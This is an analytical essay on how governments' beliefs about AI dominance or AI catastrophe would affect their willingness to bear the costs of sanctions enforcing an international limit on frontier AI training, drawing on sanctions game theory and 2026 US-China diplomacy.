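# How Perceived Stakes of AI Dominance Change States' Tolerance for Costly Enforcement

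## Sanctions, AI agreements and what is at stake: the background

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that one or more governments place on another to change its conduct or hamper it. Governments have used them in response to wars, coups and nuclear weapons programmes, and some proposals for international agreements to limit advanced AI now include them as a means of enforcement. Whether they would work there depends a good deal on how much economic loss each side would tolerate, and therefore on what each government thinks it stands to gain or lose.

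Suppose such an agreement is in force and forbids training any AI model above a certain size. One member refines a large share of the world's critical minerals and assembles much of its electronics. A whistleblower and unusual electricity use lead inspectors to a data centre in that country, where several thousand undeclared chips are training a model far over the limit. The government first denies it, then calls the project a matter of national defence and continues. Its trading partners could stop selling it chips and machine parts, stop buying its exports, or freeze its banks' assets. Any of these would hurt the violator, but they would also idle the partners' own factories that run on its minerals and raise prices for their consumers. How much would the partners give up, and for how long? And would a government that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage stop because of it?

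In research on sanctions, the sender is the state or coalition that threatens or imposes them, and the target is the state they are aimed at. In the scene above, the target is the violator and the sender is its trading partners. The perceived stakes are what a government believes it would gain or lose from the outcome of the dispute. This belief can drive policy even if it is false. Cost tolerance is the largest economic loss a government will accept to enforce a rule, if it is the sender, or to keep breaking it, if it is the target. The difficulty is that a belief that raises the sender's cost tolerance may also raise the target's.

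### The kinds of sanction and who pays for them

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or services to particular countries or buyers, or require a license for it. They work best on things the target can neither make nor buy elsewhere. Exporters in the country imposing the controls are hurt first, because they lose sales and the research funding those sales would have provided. If the target builds its own industry, the exporters may later lose those customers permanently.

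Under an import ban, the sender refuses to buy the target's goods, and the target loses income. Households and manufacturers in the sender's economy pay more for substitutes, or go without if there are none. Financial measures include freezing assets that the target holds abroad, barring loans to it and cutting its banks off from international payment systems. The sender's banks lose business, and its companies may never recover the money they have lent to or invested in the target. Other countries may also become alarmed and hold less of their wealth in the sender's currency. An embargo stops all or nearly all trade with the target, so it combines these losses.

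These measures cost a large economy little when the target is small and sells nothing that others need. The scene above is harder because the target is large and sells goods that the sender's factories depend on, which it can withhold in retaliation. If one large trading nation stays out of the coalition, its firms can also take the business that the others have given up. The sanctions then have less effect, though the sender still bears most of their cost.

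Sanctions can work through compliance or denial. Compliance means that the target stops the forbidden activity because of the threat or pain of sanctions. Denial means that sanctions physically slow the target's programme, whether or not its government changes its policy. Import bans and financial measures aim mostly at compliance, though a poorer target also has less to spend on its programme. Export controls can aim at either. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) describes American export controls as a means of slowing China's progress in AI, which is denial. In the imagined case, denial would come late because the chips are already in the building. A ban on further sales would slow the programme only as those chips wore out or as the government tried to expand.

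### Compute, and where it comes from

AI chips attract so much attention because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Such a model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the output. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

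*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds a draft treaty around this measure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours a halt to the most advanced AI development. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would also require any computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, to be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

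A rough calculation shows how the two limits work together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps half of that in practice. At that practical rate, sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand would need a little over three weeks. A violator who wants to train a model quickly therefore needs many chips in one place or closely linked, and that many chips are expensive, draw a great deal of power and come from few suppliers. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on much the same facts.

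Nearly every step has only a few suppliers. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the most advanced type, while American and Japanese firms make many of the other tools. China's strength is in materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and precision equipment, and it is the leading producer of several minor metals that the electronics industry needs.

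The two leading AI powers can each withhold goods from the other. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford University, discusses American controls on high-end AI chips and lithography equipment alongside Chinese controls on rare earths and critical minerals. Both governments had eased their controls around the time of the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, but kept the power to tighten them again. Washington allowed sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and Beijing suspended its mineral controls until November.

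It is less certain how long compute will remain a good place to apply pressure. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations each year, so their draft restricts some research as well as training. A country can also rent chips in someone else's data centre, or train its own model on the output of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. According to Fudan University, the American developer Anthropic argued in May 2026 that advanced chips remained essential for training frontier models, the most capable of their day. But Anthropic also warned that Chinese laboratories could use rented compute, distillation and gaps in the export controls to cut the American lead to a few months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and has an interest in tighter controls, but its warning also acknowledges that chip controls can be evaded.

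### Two beliefs about what is at stake

A government might consider a violation of an AI agreement very grave for either of two reasons. One is the dominance belief, that the state leading in AI will gain lasting power over the others. In the extreme form of this belief, the leading state gains what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. The other is the catastrophe belief, that forbidden AI development could bring disaster on everyone, including the violator.

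Both beliefs often concern superintelligence, a term researchers use to mean AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. But according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who speaks of "SI" may therefore mean any AI.

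Signs of something like the dominance belief are easy to find in Washington. The site menu on the White House page *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because a slogan is easy to adopt and a government can want to lead an industry without believing that the leading country will dominate the rest.

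The catastrophe belief comes in two versions. In the first, people misuse a powerful model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued before the May meeting that a model can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its makers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. In the second, the AI pursues aims that its makers did not choose and cannot correct, so it can cause harm that nobody intended. This is the main worry of Scher and colleagues, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could end in human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Sanctions policy, however, depends on what cabinets and presidents believe, and there is much less public evidence of their views than of researchers'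 views.

### No binding limit, as of late 2026

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, spent 2026 setting up ways to discuss the subject. In May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and an incident channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Neither arrangement caps training runs. Just before the September summit, Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and thought only narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible (*The Narrow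 Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). Trump gave a reason for the doubt in late September, when he said he did not want to govern the technology jointly with Xi because American AI companies would suffer (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year, Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC that the two had talked about SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". The quotations are from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and are Trump's own account of a private conversation.

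The next day, Reuters carried a more specific account, republished by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He did not use the phrase "minimum guardrails". In the Chinese foreign ministry's version, relayed in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry described no specific mechanism that the leaders had agreed. The joint text that the two approved that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, does not cover AI. Its four points,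 published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Reuters reports, citing one American official, that the two leaders reached some understanding on the use of AI in war. It does not limit the building of more capable systems. The understanding has no text, threshold or inspector, so a state cannot yet violate it in the way described in the opening scene.

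Days after the administration had again tightened its chip restrictions, Bessent told CNBC that the technological lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's: "We just need to de-risk." These remarks show that the administration valued staying ahead, but that there were sacrifices it would rather not make to do so. At the same summit Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had harmful elements. Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that the political will for their treaty, with its sanctions against holdouts, did not yet exist, and nothing agreed in Shenzhen gives much reason to think it does now.

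Any forecast of how governments would enforce an AI agreement must rely on cases that only partly resemble it. The American chip controls involve the right technology and the two most important countries, but they don't enforce an agreement, since China never promised the United States that it wouldn't train large models. Europe's sanctions on Russia after 2022 show the economic cost of giving up a major supplier, but that dispute was over a war of conquest. The nuclear cases involve a treaty, inspectors and states that defied both, but North Korea and Iran were never as important to world trade as China or the United States.

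## How the stakes enter the decisions of sender and target

In each of these cases, the sender decides whether to impose sanctions and the target decides whether to give in. Daniel Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) models how the prospect of further quarrels affects both decisions.

### Why rivals sanction often and gain little

Drezner's model, which he expanded in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), has two players, each a single rational actor that knows the other's costs. The sender moves first and can threaten to cut off some trade or finance unless the target meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender either drops the matter or carries out the threat. Carrying it out leads to deadlock, in which the exchange stops and both lose the income from it.

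Each government's payoff depends partly on what it would lose from deadlock and partly on the concession, which transfers political assets from the target to the sender. The sender may gain something it can use in the next dispute, or at least a reputation for toughness, while the target gets a reputation for backing down. How much the two governments care about this transfer depends on their conflict expectations, meaning how much they expect future disputes in which a concession made now would be used against them. Allies expect few such disputes and mostly weigh their immediate losses, while rivals expect many and so also care about what the other gains.

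In a simplified model, let *s* be the sender's loss from deadlock and *t* the target's. Let *k*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each government puts on the other's gains and losses. The sender prefers deadlock to backing down if *k* × *t* is greater than *s*, because it then values the target's loss more than it minds its own. The target will concede at most (*t* − *k* × *s*) / (1 + *k*). The divisor is 1 + *k* because each unit conceded is both a loss to the target and a gain to its rival, which the target weights by *k*. The term *k* × *s* is subtracted because deadlock would also hurt the sender, which makes it less bad for the target.

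| Relationship | Cost to sender | Cost to target | Does the sender threaten? | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies (*k* = 0.1) | 0.5 | 6 | Yes | 5.4 |
| Rivals (*k* = 1) | 0.5 | 6 | Yes | 2.75 |
| Allies (*k* = 0.1) | 4 | 6 | No | None |
| Rivals (*k* = 1) | 4 | 6 | Yes | 1 |

These rows match the pattern Drezner predicts. A sender threatens an ally only when sanctions would cost the sender little and the ally a great deal, but it then wins a significant concession. A sender will accept much higher costs to sanction a rival, and it wins smaller concessions.

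His opening examples show the contrast most clearly. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close ally, over new housing in the occupied territories. Israelis elected a new government the next year, and it agreed to freeze new settlements. Iraq came under United Nations sanctions after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It suffered damage equal to roughly half its pre-war national product but surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until an American-led coalition drove it out.

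In the table, every threat would end in a settlement, because the sender can shrink its demand to whatever the target will concede. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) presents a model in which the sender imposes sanctions only when the demand is indivisible and both sides expect a good deal of future conflict. The result is then a long deadlock between adversaries.

A limit on AI is partly divisible, since a violator could agree to unplug half of its undeclared chips or stop a training run early. But if both governments think that the first model past some capability level will determine who dominates, a partial concession is of little value to either of them, and a long deadlock is more likely than a compromise.

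### How well the model fits the record

Drezner ran the main test in *Statistical tests* (1999), a chapter of the book, using a database of 116 sanctions episodes compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The database grades each episode from outright failure to complete success. On the strictest definition, a little over 35% succeeded, and fewer than 30% failed completely. Drezner tested when senders resort to sanctions and how much targets then concede. Nobody can observe conflict expectations directly, so he used the two states' alignment as a stand-in, assuming that formal allies expect few disputes and long-standing rivals expect many. He reports that the results strongly support the model on both questions.

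This evidence is best treated as moderate, because the record is incomplete and its grading is disputed. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott admit that they probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers, as well as some that major powers imposed fairly secretly for modest goals. They also recorded few cases that ended with a threat. Threats that work are never carried out, so a record of imposed sanctions understates success. In 195 American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, Drezner found significant concessions in 66.7% of those that ended with a threat and 41.7% of those that went on to sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues put the success rate for 1900 to 1990 at 34%, while Robert Pape, going through the same cases, put it at 5%.

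Alliance is also an imprecise measure of conflict expectations, because allies differ from rivals in other ways. South Korea, for example, gave up a nuclear weapons programme under American pressure in the 1970s, but it also depended on the United States for its defence. Some of the effect attributed to conflict expectations may be due to that kind of dependence.

The book also tested the model on Russia's pressure on the fourteen other former Soviet republics in the 1990s, and it did well. In the one later test on new cases, Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied it to Russian pressure on the same countries in the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions extensively, but they achieved considerably less, and the model's predictions were less accurate. They tentatively suggest that Russia's earlier successes had led many of its neighbours to find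 other trading partners and energy suppliers.

### Two thresholds

A simpler model is enough for an all-or-nothing demand such as "stop this training run". It uses one number, the perceived stake, to represent everything a government cares about in the dispute, including its position in later disputes. A stake of 5 means that the government would give up 5% of its own country's GDP for one year to be certain of getting its way.

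The target complies if the sanctions cost it more than continuing is worth, so its cost tolerance equals its stake. A sender that wants compliance imposes sanctions if its stake multiplied by the chance of compliance exceeds its own cost. A sender that wants denial imposes them if its stake multiplied by the share of the programme they would deny exceeds that cost. The sender's cost tolerance is the larger of these two products.

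Suppose sanctions cost the sender 2 and the target 6, both states have the same stake and know it, and the sanctions can deny the target a fifth of its programme.

| Stake for each side | Would the target yield to sanctions? | Value of compliance to the sender | Value of denial to the sender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, 6 exceeds 1 | 1 | 0.2 | The sender does nothing |
| 5 | Yes, 6 exceeds 5 | 5 | 1 | The sender acts and the target yields |
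| 20 | No, 6 is less than 20 | 0 | 4 | The sender acts and the target holds out |

At a stake of 1, sanctions would work, but the stake is too low for the sender to accept their cost. The target can work this out, so it ignores any threat. At 5, the threat is believable and the target would lose more from sanctions than it would gain from the programme, so it gives in. At 20, no measure in the example would make the target give in, but the sender still accepts a cost of 2 because slowing the programme by a fifth is worth 4 to it.

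Higher shared stakes thus make the target less likely to comply, and they raise the loss the sender will accept as long as the sanctions remain as likely to work, or deny as much, as before. This condition matters at stakes between those in the table. Just below 6, the sender would accept a loss of almost 6 because the sanctions are sure to work. Just above 6, the target stops yielding and the sanctions work only through denial, so the sender's tolerance drops to 1.2, which is less than the sanctions cost. It does not return to 2 until the stake reaches 10, or to 6 until the stake reaches 30. A moderately alarmed government could therefore enforce a rule that a somewhat more alarmed one would not, if the second government's rival had become equally alarmed about losing.

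### Paying for compliance and paying for denial

Most theories of sanctions consider only whether the target complies. In *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that sanctions can decide a dispute between states only by influencing bargaining. That is reasonable for a fruit boycott or a ban on loans, but it fits AI chips less well, because a government that cannot buy or make enough of them cannot train the model, however determined it is. Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting exchange "unless the targeted country acquiesces to an articulated political demand". A restriction with no such demand falls outside his theory, so the success rates he reports are little evidence of how well denial works.

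A sender's behaviour helps show whether it wants compliance or denial. A sender that wants compliance has to name its demand and say what would end the sanctions. It also benefits from threatening first, because a threat that works spares it the cost of sanctions. A sender that wants denial should not give warning, because the target will use the time to stockpile. It also has no natural point at which to stop, since it benefits for as long as the target's programme runs slower than it otherwise would.

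The target's decision also depends on what it believes about the sender's motive. In the example, a target with a stake of 5 yields because it expects relief from a cost of 6. If it sees only an even chance that compliance would end the restrictions, yielding saves it 3 on average, which is less than its stake, so it refuses. A sender's threats are therefore weaker if the target suspects it of wanting to hold its rival back in any case, even if the sender would actually lift the sanctions.

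Denial can also make compliance slightly more likely. A target that will lose a fifth of its programme anyway has only four fifths of its stake left to defend, so in the example it would comply at stakes up to 7.5 instead of 6. At a stake of 20 it would still resist, because it would be defending 16 against a cost of 6. A sender can seek both compliance and denial. If its stake is 20 and it sees a one in ten chance that the target will comply, that chance is worth 2. In the other nine cases out of ten it still denies the target a fifth of the programme, which adds 3.6, so it would accept a cost of up to 5.6.

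All this assumes, for simplicity, that denying a fifth of the programme saves a fifth of the stake. A short delay might decide a close race but be worth nothing in a lopsided one.

### When the two stakes differ

The two governments may value the outcome differently. If the sender's stake is 20 and the target's is 5, the threat is believable and the target yields. If the stakes are reversed, the target holds out, and the sender does nothing because denying a fifth of the target's programme is worth only 1 to it. The sender wants its own alarm to grow without an increase in what the target expects to gain. Shared fear of catastrophe might have this effect, because a government that thinks its own project could kill its citizens has less reason to continue.

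Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, looked at what happens when the stakes are high for both sender and target. Studies had repeatedly found that sanctions with wide international support succeed no more often than others, even though wider support should hurt the target more. One possible explanation was that senders seek help mainly in disputes that matter greatly to both sides, where the target is least likely to concede. American sanctions on Iran from 1984 looked like an example. Washington worked hard to bring in its allies, and Iran bore considerable losses without changing its foreign policy.

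Resolve cannot be measured directly, so he looked for circumstances likely to go with it, such as a territorial dispute. The results favoured another explanation, that coalitions without an international organisation behind them tended to break up as members resumed trade with the target, which gave the target good reason to wait. These results give the two-threshold model less support than the Iranian case might suggest, though they do not refute it, since his indicators of resolve were indirect. They also suggest that "the sender" may be a dozen governments with different stakes.

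### When neither side knows the other's stake

Both the sender and the target can hide or exaggerate their resolve, and both have reasons to. Suppose the sender's stake is 8. If the sender knew that the target's stake was also 8, it would do nothing, because the target would hold out and denial would be worth less than 2. If it thinks the target's stake is equally likely to be 4 or 12, sanctions have an even chance of working and are worth 4, so it imposes them. Half the time, it will bear the losses from sanctions without gaining compliance.

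The target can exploit the sender's ignorance of its resolve. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) describes a game, devised by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers in 1999, in which the target is either weak and will give in once sanctions begin, or tough and will never give in. The sender knows only how likely each type is. A weak target therefore has an incentive to refuse at first, hoping the sender will think it is tough and back down. If weak targets always bluffed, the sender would always impose sanctions and bluffing would be pointless, so in equilibrium they bluff only some of the time. The sender carries out its threat just often enough to keep them from bluffing more.

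A weak target bluffs with probability *c*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(*V* − *bc*)], where *p* is the chance that the target is weak, *V* is the sender's stake, *c* is the sender's cost if the sanctions last, and *b* is the fraction of that cost it bears if the target soon gives in. If *c* = 2, *b* = 1/4, *p* = 1/2 and *V* = 8, a weak target bluffs 27% of the time, and 37% of all threats succeed without sanctions. If only the sender's stake changes, rising to 20, bluffing falls to 10% because calling the bluff is now worth more to the sender. The share of threats that succeed without sanctions then rises to 45%.

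But suppose the target now shares the belief that raised the sender's stake, and only one target in five is now weak. The success rate falls to 12%. Uncertainty makes the drop more gradual than in the two-threshold model, but the direction is the same.

The game also implies that, in the historical record, senders with a larger stake should see their threats work more often but the sanctions they impose work less often. This is because the share of weak targets among those that refuse shrinks as the sender's stake grows, from about one in five to one in eleven in the example with even odds.

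Morgan and Kobayashi tested this and several related predictions on a database that records threats as well as sanctions, using various measures and statistical models, and found no support for them. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires. The researchers suggest studying how governments enforce sanctions law and how firms adjust to it instead. Their results seriously weaken the more detailed predictions of this kind of model, and the percentages above are illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. Most disputes in such a database are less grave than one over a decisive strategic advantage. Governments might watch each other more closely if they believed such an advantage was at stake, but this is conjecture.

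A cruder prediction, that sanctions are more likely to succeed when they impose severe costs on the target, has held up better. A study using the same database, summarised on Poliscidata, a website for teaching political analysis, systematically varied the statistical model to test which findings held. Severe costs to the target were associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions, as was the involvement of international institutions.

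A sender can reveal something about its stake by accepting losses. In the two-threshold model, no government accepts a loss of 2 unless it values the result at more than 2, so costly sanctions are stronger evidence of its stake than a speech. Drezner traces this argument to David Baldwin and others, but points out that many successful sanctions did not cost the sender much. Evidence that the sender is serious can sway only a target that had doubted it. A target with a stake of 20 may fully believe the threat and still prefer losing 6 to conceding.

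### When the cost can change

The result in the example depends heavily on the fixed cost of 6. Suppose instead that the sender could scale up its sanctions indefinitely, always losing 1 for every 3 that the target lost. At a stake of 20, it could inflict 21 at a cost of 7, and the target would yield. Compliance falls as shared stakes rise only if there is a limit on the harm that the sender can inflict or is willing to pay to inflict. There usually is a limit, because the sender runs out of trade to stop and tends to use the cheapest measures first, so each further step costs it more for the same effect.

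Iraq's case suggests that even a very high ceiling may be too low, although national losses overstate the pressure on the people who decide. Authoritarian governments can shift the burden away from their most powerful supporters, as Drezner notes, and can reward them with scarce goods. If the people whose support the leader needs feel only a third of a loss of 6, the leader may treat it as a loss of 2. The example also counts the cost only once, as a percentage of one year's GDP, but real sanctions may last for years.

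Governments can change these costs before a dispute begins. In the model of Felbermayr and colleagues, each side divides its resources between ordinary production and preparation for economic conflict. A likely sender might build up a monopoly on a critical product and set up the agencies needed to police its exports. A likely target can stockpile or find other suppliers, but doing so gives up some gains from trade. Both pay for these preparations even if nobody ever imposes sanctions.

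Preparation can lead a state to defy a demand it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose the target's stake is 5 and it can spend 1 in advance to cut its losses under sanctions from 6 to 3. Defying the sender then loses it 4 in total, which is less than its stake, so it refuses. The higher a government thinks the stakes are, the more it can justify spending on preparation, and the less reliable the sender's original estimate of 6 becomes. Russia may have faced similar preparation by its neighbours in the 2000s, if Hillebrand and Bervoets are right about why they became harder to coerce.

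## Belief in dominance and belief in catastrophe

Two governments can think a violation equally grave and still respond differently, because one expects the violator to gain something and the other expects the violation to bring disaster on everyone, including the violator. The two-threshold model is too simple for AI because it represents the stake as a single number, such as 20, whatever the government hopes or fears.

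*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" and the "extinction doctrine" both expect superintelligence soon and think it will overwhelm any opponent. They differ mainly over whether its builders could control it. A government could therefore move from one belief to the other by changing its mind about one technical question, or give some weight to both. The third group expects AI to automate much human work without letting one state prevail over the others or ending civilisation. A government that agreed with this group would have a stake nearer 1 than 20, and would be very unlikely to fight an economic war over a training run.

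### A prize that only one side can win

Under the dominance belief, whatever power the violator gains, its rival loses. Delay is valuable to the sender because setting the violator back a year might let the sender finish first. The sender gets most of this benefit, so it has reason to accept the burden of denial even if nobody helps.

But the sender could also win the prize. Suppose it thinks a lead of its own would be worth 20, and the agreement's other members could inflict a loss of 6 on it. It then has the same reason to break the rule as the target. MIRI, the institute behind the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, acknowledges that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and the others are not sure they can stop it, those with enough chips may abandon the agreement and join the race. The target can foresee this too, and will doubt that compliance would end the sanctions.

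Countries that cannot build leading models have less reason to take part in sanctions. If they expect whichever rival wins to dominate them, sanctioning one only helps the other, at their own expense. An American ally might still join because it would much rather live under American dominance than Chinese, or because Washington pressed it to. Otherwise, these countries have more to gain from a rule that stops both rivals.

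### A danger to the violator as well

The target in the earlier example values continuing at 20 and would lose 6 under sanctions. If it comes to believe that its own project might cause a disaster, and counts that risk as a loss of 16, its net stake falls to 4, below the loss from sanctions, so it complies. The fear need not be extreme, since a 2% chance of a disaster that a government would give up eight years' GDP to avoid counts as a loss of 16 on this scale.

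Sanctions of 6 change the target's decision only if it puts the chance of the same disaster between 1.75% and 2.5%. Below that range, its net stake would exceed 6 and it would hold out. Above it, the feared loss would exceed the prize and the target would stop without any sanctions. Persuasion can therefore substitute for additional sanctions. To reduce the net stake of a target that fears no disaster from 20 to below 6, the sender can either inflict more than 14 in additional damage or convince the target that the project carries an expected loss of that size. Persuasion takes far fewer resources, if the evidence exists and the target trusts whoever presents it.

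The feared loss counts only to the extent that stopping would prevent it. If the target sees a 50% chance that somebody else will build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping reduces its expected loss by 8 instead of 16. Its net stake is then 12 and it holds out, although it is just as frightened as before. For a similar reason, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but needs to know that the other will hold back too. A sender that keeps training its own large models while sanctioning another state will have trouble providing that assurance.

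Denial may also be worth less to a sender that fears catastrophe than to one that seeks dominance. A rival delayed long enough to finish second may lose the whole prize, but delaying a catastrophe helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to make the technology safer or to change the violator's mind.

Shared fear creates a free-rider problem, because every government benefits from enforcement whether or not it contributes. Suppose ten equal trading partners each have a stake of 20 in stopping the project. If all ten join the sanctions, each loses 2 and the target loses 6. The target will stop if its loss exceeds its net stake, which the partners think is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. Joint sanctions therefore have an even chance of success, which is worth 10 to each partner. But any one partner contributes only 0.6 of the target's loss, which raises the chance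 of success by five percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to the partner, half of what it loses by joining. Each would rather leave the sanctions to the others, and if all reason this way, no one imposes them.

A government that was afraid enough would join regardless of what the others did. In this example, that happens when its stake exceeds 40. Governments that are only worried are likely to wait for somebody else.

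MIRI describes the same difficulty. Early members must bear most of the cost of monitoring outsiders, and small countries may hesitate because that cost is large for them. Companies outside the coalition keep the profits if a risky project succeeds, but would not pay for the damage if it destroyed everyone. MIRI's remedies include banning imports of outsiders' AI services and giving members access to supervised computing clusters. These would give each government its own reason to join, in addition to the shared one of avoiding catastrophe.

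Fear of catastrophe may make states tolerate non-economic losses, such as having inspectors inside their laboratories. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that governments more convinced of large-scale AI risk would care less about preserving their sovereignty. States that feared nuclear war set a precedent by accepting more international inspection than ever before. However, Finke expects sanctions to have little effect, and thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless they could switch off one another's AI infrastructure.

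### The four combinations

The sender and the target may hold the same belief or different ones. The table keeps the cost of sanctions to the target at 6. It sets the value of the target's prize at 20 and the loss the target fears, if any, at 16.

| Sender's belief | Target's belief | Target's net stake | Does it comply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Dominance | 20 | No | The sender may join the race |
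| Dominance | Catastrophe | 4 if it trusts the sender to stop, 12 if it half expects a rival project | Only if it trusts the sender | The sender must restrain itself |
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 4 | Yes | Each sender wants the others to pay |
| Catastrophe | Dominance | 20 | No | The sender may run out of ways to hurt the target |

When both states believe in dominance, the likely result is long-lasting denial. An ambitious sender and a fearful target could reach an agreement, but the sender would have to accept inspection of its own laboratories, which it very much wants to avoid. The fearful state might even impose its own sanctions on its ambitious rival. If both states are afraid, the 4 holds only if stopping removes the danger, so they still need a way to verify each other's restraint.

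Suppose, as in the last row, that the sender sees a 10% chance of a disaster that it would give ten years' GDP to avoid. Its stake is 100, and even if delay saved it only a fifth of that, it would accept a loss of 20 to slow the project. The constraint is now its leverage rather than its willingness to pay. To win compliance, it must impose losses of more than 20 on the target, and it may not control enough of the target's trade to do so. It could add a payment to the sanctions. Slightly more than 14 would be enough to win compliance, and the sender would willingly pay it, but other governments might then start dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop.

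Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a case of this kind in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a reckless leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. By the arithmetic used here, those odds would attract only someone who counts everyone's death as less than nineteen times as bad as the prize is good, which for a prize of 20 means less than four years' GDP. A leader who took the 5% seriously would probably refuse, so the dangerous leaders are those who dismiss the risk or value the prize almost without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares think an alliance of frightened great powers could still deter such a leader, but they ultimately rely on the threat of force.

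Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse similar choices without sanctions. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. In their game, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The payoff for a safe win is 1, the loser gets 1 − *W*, and an uncontrolled system costs both states *C*. For a state considering whether to race against a rival that has paused, pausing is better if

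*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *P* / *P*ᴿ) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning if both pause and *P*ᴿ its chance if it alone races.

Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause even while its rival races only if that figure is above 8.9. Between the two values, it will pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's payoff, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state with a weaker belief in dominance therefore needs less fear of catastrophe to find restraint worthwhile.

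These results support the reasoning about shared fear, but they depend on an assumed 15% risk and offer little evidence about the mixed cases. Roussel and colleagues give both players the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to future work. One of their outcomes has a cautious leader and a reckless laggard, but this results from a gap in capability. The laggard races because it would probably lose if it paused.

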